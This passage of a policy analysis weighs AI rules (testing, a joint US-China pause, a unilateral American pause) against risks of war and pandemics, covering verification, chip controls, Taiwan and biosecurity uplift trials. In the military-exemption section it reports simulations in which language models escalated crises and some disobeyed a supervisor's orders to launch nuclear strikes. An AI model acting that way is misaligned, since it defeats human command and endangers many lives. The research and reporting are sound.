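After that war, UN inspectors dismantled most of what remained. They left in December 1998, and the United States and Britain then bombed Iraq for four days because it had obstructed the inspectors. Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years. They returned in November 2002 and had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme by the time the United States invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

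Iraq's disarmament had largely worked, but it didn't prevent the war. Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret and kept poor records, so it couldn't prove they were gone. Saddam also wanted Iran to think he might still have some. The inspections weren't to blame for the invasion, since the American government had other reasons to remove him, but the unresolved accusations gave it a public case for war.

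In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, judged that the attacks had effectively destroyed Iran's ability to enrich uranium with centrifuges. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had set back Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could no longer confirm where that uranium was.

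In both countries, bombing destroyed equipment but left outsiders knowing less about what remained. The same could happen with AI. Chips are bulky and hard to replace, especially under an embargo, so bombing a data centre might delay a country's AI programme for a long time. But a government can copy its trained models, which are computer files, and move them before an attack. Afterwards, it would have a stronger motive to continue in secret.

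Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons, so their cases don't show what would happen if the United States or China bombed the other's data centres. The closest precedents are decisions not to attack, such as the American decision in the early 1960s to leave China's nuclear programme alone. Under Rule B, the joint pause, the United States and China would therefore be more likely to use force against a third country that kept training than against each other. That would be less dangerous, unless the country had a powerful ally.

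### False alarms and hidden programmes

Permitted and forbidden work would use the same chips, so inspectors could mistake one for the other. A sudden rise in a data centre's power use might mean a secret training run, or just heavier customer use. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked the same from outside although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, but no comparable measurement yet shows whether an AI system is dangerous.

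Rule B requires measuring only the size of a training run, which is easier, but how easy depends on the limit. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 5 × 10^14 operations a second at half its top speed. A cheat could exceed MIRI's limit in a month with about 770 of these chips, which would fit in one modest building. If Rule B's limit were 100 times higher, the cheat would need about 77,000 chips, which would be much harder to hide.

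That advantage shrinks as algorithms improve. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, after a one-year pause, 26,000 hidden chips could do what 77,000 could do at the start. Inspectors could lower the limit, but they would then have to watch more sites and would raise more false alarms.

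False alarms can outnumber real ones even when the inspections are good. Suppose inspectors make 1,000 checks a year, each at a different site, and two of the sites are cheating. Each check catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 2% of innocent sites. The share of alarms that are false is:

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp]

Here p is the share of sites that cheat, d is the chance of catching a cheat, and f is the chance of flagging an innocent site. With these invented numbers, inspectors catch 1.8 cheats on average but flag about 20 innocent sites, so 92% of alarms are false. The table shows what happens if they check every flagged site a second time.

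| Method | Cheats flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1.8 | 20 | 92% |
| A second check with unrelated errors | 1.6 | 0.4 | 20% |
| A second check that repeats half of the false alarms | 1.6 | 10 | 86% |

A second check helps a great deal if it uses a different kind of evidence, such as a visit after a suspicious satellite image. It helps much less if the same innocent cause, such as an unusual cooling system, misleads both checks. A second check also lets a few more cheats escape by wrongly clearing them. A government that treated every alarm as proof would accuse many innocent sites, while one used to false alarms might ignore a real violation.

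Both kinds of error have happened. In 1998, American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, but American inspectors who visited the next year found empty tunnels. The Soviet Union, by contrast, signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded a huge secret weapons programme, which Western governments didn't fully understand until defectors described it around 1990. Neither case led to war. The convention had no inspectors, though, and North Korea let the Americans in only after long negotiations that included food aid.

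MIRI's draft sets much shorter deadlines. An accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council orders a surprise inspection, the country must open the site within 24 hours. Each country can face up to 20 of these inspections a year, which would be about enough to check all the alarms in the example. But the Council must approve an inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites, the sites most likely to start a war between them.

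Rule B could avoid this by giving each side a fixed number of inspections that the other can't refuse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each side up to 18 a year. But inspection rights settle disputes only while both governments want the agreement. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and Fujimoto and Benz note that the treaty expired in February 2026.

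Countries would suspect each other even without an agreement, so only the disputes that the rule adds count against it. A large secret data centre in China would worry Washington today, even though it wouldn't break a promise. Under Rule B, Washington could also take it as proof that China had never intended to comply.

### Chip controls and a war over Taiwan

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the world's most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to these chips. Some people fear the restrictions make an invasion more likely, while others think they make China less able to win one.

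The political scientist Dale Copeland's theory of trade and war supports the first view. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), he argues that trade keeps the peace only while states expect it to continue. A state that depends heavily on imports and expects to lose them may fight before it grows weaker.

Suppose peace with trade is worth 100 units to a dependent country, peace without trade is worth 60, and war is worth 70. If q is the chance that trade continues, peace is worth 60 + 40q on average, so the country prefers war when q falls below 25%. If it could replace most of the imports itself, and peace without trade were therefore worth 90, it would never prefer war. In this example, restrictions are most dangerous when a country expects to lose its supply but has not yet built a substitute.

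Japan in 1941 is the standard case. It bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. In July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, which soon became a complete oil embargo. Japan's reserves would last at most about two years, so its navy would become less able to fight each month it waited. In December, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and moved to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

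But the embargo was also a response to aggression. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 with the help of American oil. Continued sales might have supplied further conquests and led to a later war against a stronger Japan. The case shows that an embargo can make an attack come sooner, but not that the embargo caused the conflict.

Chips also differ from oil. China's economy and armed forces can operate without the newest AI chips, whereas Japan's fleet could not sail without fuel. Japan could pump oil from captured wells, but an invading army that captured TSMC's factories would still need foreign machines, materials and engineers to run them, and the fighting might destroy the factories. These differences would matter less if Chinese leaders believed that AI would decide which country dominated the world. They might then attack even if they expected the factories to be destroyed, because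 the destruction would cut off the American supply too.

#### The controls at the end of 2026

American policy has become looser for some chips and stricter for others. In December 2025, President Trump decided to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the best. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials hoped that limited sales would slow China's efforts to make its own chips without giving up the American lead.

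The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law in January. Officials now consider applications to sell the H200 and weaker chips to China case by case, after previously refusing almost all of them. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, and China may receive at most half as many units of a product as American customers have bought. Officials still normally refuse applications for more powerful chips. Sales have been small. According to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia*, a Romanian report on Nvidia's accounts, licensed H200 sales to China brought in less than 1% of the company's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026.

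Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting chips in other countries. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

On 16 November 2026, the US government moved to restrict that route. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that offers companies from China and other restricted countries large amounts of computing power. The threshold is the capacity of about 760 H100s. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because officials suspect that chips sent there may end up in China. Officials will judge data-centre applications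 individually, so the rule is not a complete ban.

On Copeland's theory, this rule matters more than the small H200 sales suggest, because it threatens a supply that Chinese companies already use and expected to grow. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China could restrict exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which American manufacturers need. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said in Fakti.bg's *Expert* that he expected further chip restrictions and rising tension over the next few months.

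#### Which way the controls push

So far, both governments have kept the dispute economic. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen days after the November rule, at a summit NDTV describes as friendly. According to Chinese state media, as reported in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026), Xi urged Trump to do the right thing on Taiwan, and Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. This is one side's account, and it doesn't link Taiwan to chips. Four years of controls without a war are mildly reassuring, but a rare event could easily not happen in that time.

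Controls could also reduce the risk of war by slowing Chinese military AI, which would make an invasion of Taiwan harder to win. They may also encourage China to develop its own chips, which would reduce its fear of being cut off. But the risk of destroying TSMC's factories may currently discourage China from invading. Controls weaken that restraint by denying China the factories' best chips, and China would lose even less from their destruction if it became self-sufficient.

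China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI industry, and in deciding whether to invade, its leaders would also consider military strength, Taiwanese politics and the likely American response. Chip controls therefore probably have only a small effect on the risk of invasion, which they could raise or lower, but even a small effect could matter. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought an invasion would raise the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 from about 3.3% to 10%. If controls made an invasion one percentage point more likely, they would add at least 6,700 expected deaths from nuclear weapons (0.01 × 6.7% × 10 million), besides those from conventional fighting.

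### Whether one-sided restraint invites aggression

If a country slows its AI alone, its rivals might catch up, and they might also conclude that it lacks the will to defend itself. The usual historical example is Britain, which cut its armed forces after the First World War and was poorly prepared when Hitler began to rearm. But an AI pause would leave American nuclear weapons, ships and alliances as they were. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press found that leaders judging an opponent's threats during a crisis look mainly at the opponent's current power and interests, not at whether it backed down before. If he is right, China would learn little about American resolve from a pause on training runs.

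Restraint sometimes succeeded during the Cold War, but rivals sometimes exploited it. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar cuts eight days later. By contrast, an informal halt to nuclear testing that began in 1958 ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union suddenly resumed testing after preparing in secret while the United States waited. It soon exploded the largest bomb ever tested. In 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, but the Soviet Union expanded its programme.

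Restraint did not lead to an attack in any of these cases. When it failed, the rival gained ground in the field where the other had held back. An American AI pause is more likely to end that way than in an invasion. But losing ground can also be dangerous. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a technology race is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched.

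Rule C, the American pause, would tend to leave the United States and China closely matched. With the nine-month lead assumed earlier, China would catch up just as American politicians were deciding whether to end the pause early. They might then restart in a panic, with less caution than before. MIRI's researchers estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up even sooner, only about six months into an American pause.

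A government can reduce this danger by making its restraint conditional. The United States could announce that it would resume training if China trained a model above a stated size, and offer to extend the pause if China joined. That would give China a reason to hold back, as Bush's offer did for Gorbachev. But without inspections, the United States might not know in time whether China was holding back.

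### Whether military exemptions move AI into weapons

Rules B and C cover military developers, but defence ministries would press for an exemption. An exemption could cause the shift to military work that Bostrom fears. Foreign inspectors would also be least welcome at military sites.

When a treaty restricts one activity but permits a similar one, work often moves to the permitted kind. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships but allowed the main naval powers to convert some unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere permitted them underground, so the superpowers moved their tests there and continued for decades. That treaty still protected people from radioactive fallout, so a rule with an exemption can be useful.

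With AI, the shift could be fast because companies already work for both markets. Fujimoto and Benz describe partnerships between defence contractors and leading AI companies, and an American programme that uses AI to help commanders interpret information and make decisions faster. The programme also aims to include nuclear command and communications.

Suppose armed forces use 5% of the computing power for the largest training runs and civilian developers use 95%. If a pause exempted the military and a tenth of the idle civilian capacity moved to military projects, military use would rise from 5% to 14.5% of the original total, nearly three times as much. Total training would still fall by about 86%, but the remaining work could be more threatening.

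Some research gives reason to worry about using language models to advise commanders in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz report an experiment in which five models played national leaders in simulated crises. All of them tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a later study of 12 models, some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. The models in these simulations had far more freedom than an army would give them, so we can't use the results to estimate how likely a real attack is.

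Several things would limit how much work moved. Military budgets might not pay for all the idle chips, some researchers would refuse weapons work, and secrecy slows collaboration. It might also be impossible to pass any law without an exemption. If the rule is one-sided, a narrow exemption for defensive work, such as protecting networks, could even reassure a government that feared falling behind.

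In a joint agreement, however, an exemption would undermine the main benefit. Each government fears the other's military AI more than its chatbots, and would know that the military work was continuing out of sight. A better compromise might let inspectors count the chips at military sites and measure their power use without seeing what they compute. These checks would reveal some secrets, but far fewer than full access would.

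### Comparing Rules B and C

The following judgements apply to the rules as written, without military exemptions.

| Route to war | Rule B: joint pause | Rule C: American pause |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement by force | Possible, most likely against a third country | Very unlikely, because the rule covers only American companies |
| Disputes over cheating | The largest added risk | Almost none, because China has promised nothing |
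| Chip controls | Lower risk if the agreement eases controls on China | Higher risk if Washington tightens controls to protect its lead |
| One-sided restraint | Small risk unless one side cheats | Little risk of attack, but some risk of a hurried restart |
| Pressure for a military exemption | Strong, because foreign inspectors would visit | Strong, because China would still be training |

The terms of Rule B would have to look fair to China. Hatz writes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could see a joint pause in much the same way if the pause froze an American lead and kept the chip controls in place.

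Rule B could create disputes that lead to more wars than it prevents. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pause produces a serious accusation of cheating, and that one such accusation in 20 leads to war. That adds half a percentage point to the risk of war, or at least 7,500 expected deaths. If the rule also halved the 3.3% chance of a war over AI from the earlier example, it would prevent at least 25,000 expected deaths and still be well worth having. If it cut that chance by only a tenth, it would prevent about 5,000 and do more harm than good.

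Rule C creates fewer new disputes, but it has less chance of preventing a war. It might calm China for a few months while alarming the United States. Its effect on the risk of war depends mostly on what Washington does with its chip controls during the pause. If Washington tightened them to stop China from catching up while American companies were paused, it would add to China's fear of being cut off. If it left them alone and offered to make the pause joint, Rule C could become a first step towards Rule B.

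## Estimate the effect on pandemics

A rule that stops AI models from helping someone make a pathogen may also slow scientists who use the models to make vaccines. The rule's net effect on pandemics is the harm from attacks it prevents, minus the harm from outbreaks that better tools would have stopped, whether those outbreaks began naturally, in a laboratory accident or with a deliberate release.

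### How researchers measure uplift

Researchers call the help that a model gives an attacker "uplift" and usually express it as a ratio. If 10% of people complete a task with a model and 5% complete it with only the internet, the uplift is twofold. The ratio doesn't show how likely success was without the model, since a rise from one in a million to two in a million is also twofold.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three ways to test for misuse. In automated tests, the model answers questions on its own. In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from it. In a human uplift trial, researchers give some participants a model and others only the internet, then compare how they do. Only a trial measures uplift directly, but a careful one takes many weeks, and companies often have just days or a few weeks between finishing a model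 and releasing it.

Models help a great deal on written tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The models alone often did better than novices using them. On one virology test, experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

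Answering questions is much easier than laboratory work, though. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratories. It also predicts that uplift will vary between attackers. A lone novice gains information but still lacks practical skill. A state programme is already capable, so it may gain little in relative terms, but even a small improvement could matter more than the novice's.

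### The largest laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help people do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks, safe substitutes for the skills needed to produce a virus. They randomly assigned some participants to use the leading models of the time, with safety filters switched off, and the rest to use only the internet.

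Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

So few people in either group succeeded that the trial can't rule out that models helped. If models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The researchers also combined results from all five tasks, and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models could therefore have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. People with models also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish it.

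Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and those with access to models thought less of them by the end than in the second week.

The result surprised forecasters too. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict it (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of people with models and 12% of those without would complete the core sequence. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the actual result.

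The trial could overstate or understate the risk. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which most attackers would not have. But the participants had only four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with models never showed the models a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

### What mid-2025 models can show about today's

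The trial's baseline for novices should remain useful, but its estimate of uplift is already out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' laboratory notes and conversations with the models. On one step that people could do entirely on a computer, the original analysis had counted 56 people with models as successful, but only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and many had followed bad advice.

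This changes how to read the low success rate, because better models would help people who failed because the models were wrong, but would not much help people who failed because they were clumsy. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), a post for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that inexperience was never a dependable protection. But only another trial could show whether models that now answer the old questions correctly would help a new group of novices finish the work.

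No laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared by November 2026. The closest is a small study in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection, in which novices wrote plans but did no laboratory work. The study also measured only how much danger releasing Beam would add, by comparing it with Kimi K3, a model already available. If both models helped equally, the added danger would be close to zero, even if they helped a lot. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

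In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, one of the people who ran the 2025 trial says that skilled staff are harder to find than money. He puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and proposes a new trial about every six months. Rule A, the testing rule, could make developers pay for these trials jointly without requiring one before each release.

### What developers say about their own models

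Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty", and allowed only vetted people and organisations to access it directly.

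These judgements seem more alarming than the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues, but they concern models about a year newer. Anthropic also uses them to choose precautions, so it may treat a model as dangerous before anyone has shown that it is. The judgements are not independent, since Anthropic defines the thresholds, runs most of the tests and sells the models. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the CB-2 threshold used to refer to assisting expert-backed teams with moderate resources, but now requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this change a clarification, but the new threshold sounds harder to meet.

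Outsiders can check only part of this. MCNAIR reviewed the September judgement and notes that it depends on tests that people have to run by hand. If Rule A let each developer choose its own threshold, the regulator would have the same problem. The rule should therefore define the dangerous level and give the regulator access to the test results.

Safeguards also need testing. Biosecurity experts who test chatbots told the New York Times that several chatbots had given them detailed and dangerous advice (SFist, *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons*, 2026). The companies replied that the information was already public and did not enable real harm. Both sides could be right about individual answers, so trials that measure what people can do with a chatbot's help are more informative than alarming transcripts.

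### What forecasters expect

To estimate how many deaths uplift would cause, an analyst needs to know how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. Nobody has measured either, so the available numbers are forecasts.

The largest study is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The table gives the experts' median answers.

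| Situation | Chance in the year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protected AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecast implies that the risk has been 1.5% a year since then.

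That is probably too high. Parry and colleagues began their survey after o3's result, and their median forecaster still put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, even though their definition also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, after learning that models had barely helped the novices, the median among those who answered again was 0.2%. The two surveys asked different people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that forecasters worry less about a high test score once a model has achieved it and no epidemic has followed.

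Parry and colleagues also asked what would happen if a later trial found that 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without, a fivefold uplift. The median forecast rose to 0.7%. Even a large uplift would only about double the risk, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and time.

The baseline includes accidents, which Rule A would not prevent. The influenza pandemic of 1977, which many virologists trace to a laboratory or a vaccine trial, killed about 700,000 people by a common estimate. One such event in 80 years is a rate of 1.25% a year, about four times the experts' baseline. So the forecasts may be too low for accidents even if they are too high for attacks.

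### What Rule A would prevent

In the institute's influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk (1.25 − 0.3). The two safeguards together leave only 0.1 of those points. The institute's summary gives no separate figure for each, but we can estimate one by assuming that they work equally well and independently. If each removes a share s of the added risk, then:

(1 − s)² = 0.1/0.95

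This makes s about 68%, so protecting AI models would remove 68% of the added risk if nobody screened DNA orders. If screening were already in place, protecting models would remove only another 22%, because screening would already stop many of the same attacks.

Companies already protect their models to some extent. The next table assumes that they would provide three-quarters of this protection without Rule A, so the rule is responsible for the remaining quarter. The middle row uses the rise from 0.3% to 0.7% in the survey by Parry and colleagues.

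| Risk added by unprotected AI, per year | Rule A's reduction without DNA screening | Rule A's reduction with DNA screening |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| 0.4 points | 0.07 points | 0.02 points |
| 0.95 points | 0.16 points | 0.05 points |

Some DNA companies screen their orders and others don't, so a reasonable central estimate is a reduction of about 0.05 percentage points a year. Rule A would then prevent 50 expected deaths a year if each epidemic killed 100,000 people, and 12,500 if each killed 25 million, as Covid may have done. Most epidemics above the survey's threshold would probably kill much closer to 100,000, but the rare large ones would account for most of the deaths.

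The estimated reductions in existential risk are far smaller. In the middle row, Rule A removes roughly a tenth of all the remaining risk of a human-caused epidemic. If it also removed a tenth of Ord's estimated risk from engineered pandemics, which averages 0.034% a year, the annual risk would fall by about 0.003 percentage points, or by about 0.00001 points using the superforecasters' extinction estimate. Both figures assume that the rule works as well against a group able to threaten humanity's survival as against a lone novice, and it probably would not.

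The estimate is also weak because an attacker needs only one capable model without safeguards. If nine developers comply and a tenth releases an equally capable model without safeguards, the rule may remove almost none of the danger, because attackers will use the tenth model. The institute's safeguards included keeping model weights private, which Rule A doesn't require. Rule A's benefit therefore depends on how far the protected models are ahead of the best open-weight ones.

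### How much AI helps to stop outbreaks

AI has already changed some of the science behind vaccines and drugs. Google researchers won a Nobel Prize for a model that predicts the structure of proteins, which helps scientists see what a drug or vaccine must target. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reports that in 2025 a model produced a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave that pointed to a possible treatment.

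It is less clear how many lives such advances would save in a pandemic, because design is rarely the slowest step. In January 2020, Moderna and American government scientists settled the design of their Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it in December, after eleven months spent mostly on trials and building up production. A tool that designed the vaccine in an hour would have saved only days, though one that predicted which candidates would fail might have saved more.

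Results from drug trials have been similar so far. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80% to 90% of drug candidates discovered with AI had passed the first phase of human trials, compared with a historical rate of 40% to 65%. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, only about 40% passed, close to the usual rate. The sample was small, and few of the drugs were for infectious diseases.

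Earlier detection would help only if governments acted on it. In the last days of December 2019, automated systems such as HealthMap and BlueDot picked up reports of unusual pneumonia in Wuhan at about the same time as ProMED, a mailing list run by human experts. China did not close the city until 23 January, so slow decisions delayed the response far more than slow detection did.

Governments expect AI to do better in future. In October 2026, Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect threats earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reproduces the announcement, reports £100 million in government funding and up to £200 million more in computing, model credits and other support from OpenAI and Anthropic. These plans reflect officials' hopes and aren't evidence of what AI can deliver.

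For a rough estimate of the effect of a delay, suppose AI would eventually prevent a fifth of the 250,000 expected deaths a year from pandemics like Covid, or 50,000 a year. A rule that delayed all of this progress by one month would lead to about 4,200 more deaths in total, and a one-year delay would lead to 50,000. The one-fifth is an assumption, and the experience of Covid suggests that it may be too high unless governments also speed up trials and production.

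### Refusals, missing data and vetted access

Rule A's safeguards could harm research more than its one-month delay, because the safeguards are permanent. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens will also block some questions from people trying to stop those pathogens. METR warns in a post that such refusals will matter more as models become more useful to scientists.

As with inspections of data centres, most alarms would be false, because honest users far outnumber attackers. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions, ten of them from attackers. A filter that blocks 95% of attackers' questions and 1% of legitimate ones would stop nine or ten questions from attackers and about 10,000 from honest users. Most blocked users would lose only a few minutes, but virologists and vaccine developers would be blocked most often, because their work looks most like an attacker's.

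If refusals deprived defenders of a tenth of AI's eventual benefit, they would cause 5,000 deaths a year on the earlier assumptions. Companies would make three-quarters of these refusals even without Rule A, so the rule would be responsible for 1,250 of those deaths. With a reduction of 0.05 percentage points in the annual chance of an epidemic, the rule would prevent more deaths than it caused only if the average epidemic killed more than 2.5 million people.

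Vetted access can improve this balance. A developer checks who a researcher is and where they work, then gives them a less restricted version of the model. If vetting restored 90% of the lost benefit, Rule A would cause 125 deaths a year instead of 1,250, and the average epidemic would have to kill only 250,000 people for the rule to save lives overall. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos 5.1 and the access promised to the British lab both follow this approach.

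Vetting users has drawbacks. Large universities can easily pass a background check, but a small laboratory in a poor country, which might be the first to see a new outbreak, may struggle. Checks that take weeks are little use in an emergency, so developers would have to approve public health laboratories in advance. Vetting can also miss insiders. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although a National Academy of Sciences review found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove this. If the FBI was right, the scientist would probably have passed any check. Developers should therefore keep records of what vetted users ask and limit each user to the kind of help their work requires.

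Limits on biological data can keep information about dangerous viruses out of a model's training, so that the model never learns the relevant patterns. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left out viruses that infect humans and other animals. Users can't prompt a model to reveal what it never learned, although someone with the missing data could train it further. Leaving out the data also makes a model worse at helping to design vaccines against those viruses. NTI, a Washington security organisation, identifies data as a bottleneck for biological AI, which suggests that such limits would substantially hinder both attackers and defenders. The limits make most sense for the small fraction of data that would help an attacker most, with vetted researchers still able to use it.

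### What the pauses would do

Rules B and C, the joint and American pauses, would leave existing models in use, including those that Anthropic places at CB-1. They would mainly delay models that could replace rare experts, along with any medical benefits those models could bring.

Limits on the size of training runs would also miss many specialised tools. A relatively small model trained on detailed biological data can design new viruses that attack bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Such limits would not stop anyone from building a model like this, whether for beneficial or harmful purposes. A pause would therefore harm vaccine research less than it seems, but it would also protect less against pandemics.

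For Rule B, suppose the next generation of models would add 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk without safeguards, and companies' own safeguards would halve that increase. Postponing those models for a year would then avoid 0.2 percentage points of risk once. If the delay also held back all of AI's help against pandemics, and 50,000 people died as a result, it would prevent as many deaths on average as it caused only if the average epidemic killed 25 million people. If specialised tools provided most of that help and kept improving, the delay might cause 10,000 deaths, and the average epidemic would have to kill 5 million people for the delay to break even.

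With the nine-month delay assumed earlier, Rule C would reduce both effects by a quarter. It could also increase the risk of an attack if Chinese developers, once ahead, protected their models less well than American companies would have.

### Controls on DNA synthesis

A government can also make attacks harder without regulating AI. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. These checks can stop an attacker from getting the DNA, whichever AI model gave the advice.

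American policy on such screening has changed repeatedly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a requirement for federally funded researchers, which an executive order overturned in 2025. The order called for a replacement within 90 days, but more than 400 days later Senator Ossoff's office (2026) was still asking whether there was one. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the government has since issued a policy for federally funded research, but Congress would have to act to cover other buyers.

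A bill introduced in January 2026 would require DNA companies to screen both orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In June, researchers, biotechnology companies and AI companies asked Congress to make screening compulsory, according to Legis1. The AI companies may be right, though they have an obvious interest in a rule that applies to another industry.

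Screening has three advantages over Rule A. It works against people who use unprotected models or no AI at all, so it can reduce the baseline risk as well as the part that AI adds. It also lets vaccine researchers keep using the best available model. Finally, gaps in screening are easier to close, because an attacker has to place a new order each time they need DNA and a new law would apply to all later orders, whereas nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

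DNA screening is probably cheaper than Rule A too, because the DNA industry is so small. Rule A could cost the American economy about $10 billion, a twelfth of the loss assumed for a one-year pause. If the industry sold $5 billion of DNA a year and screening cost 5% of sales, it would cost $250 million, a fortieth as much as Rule A. The sales figure and the 5% are both assumptions, but screening would have to be implausibly expensive to cost more than Rule A.

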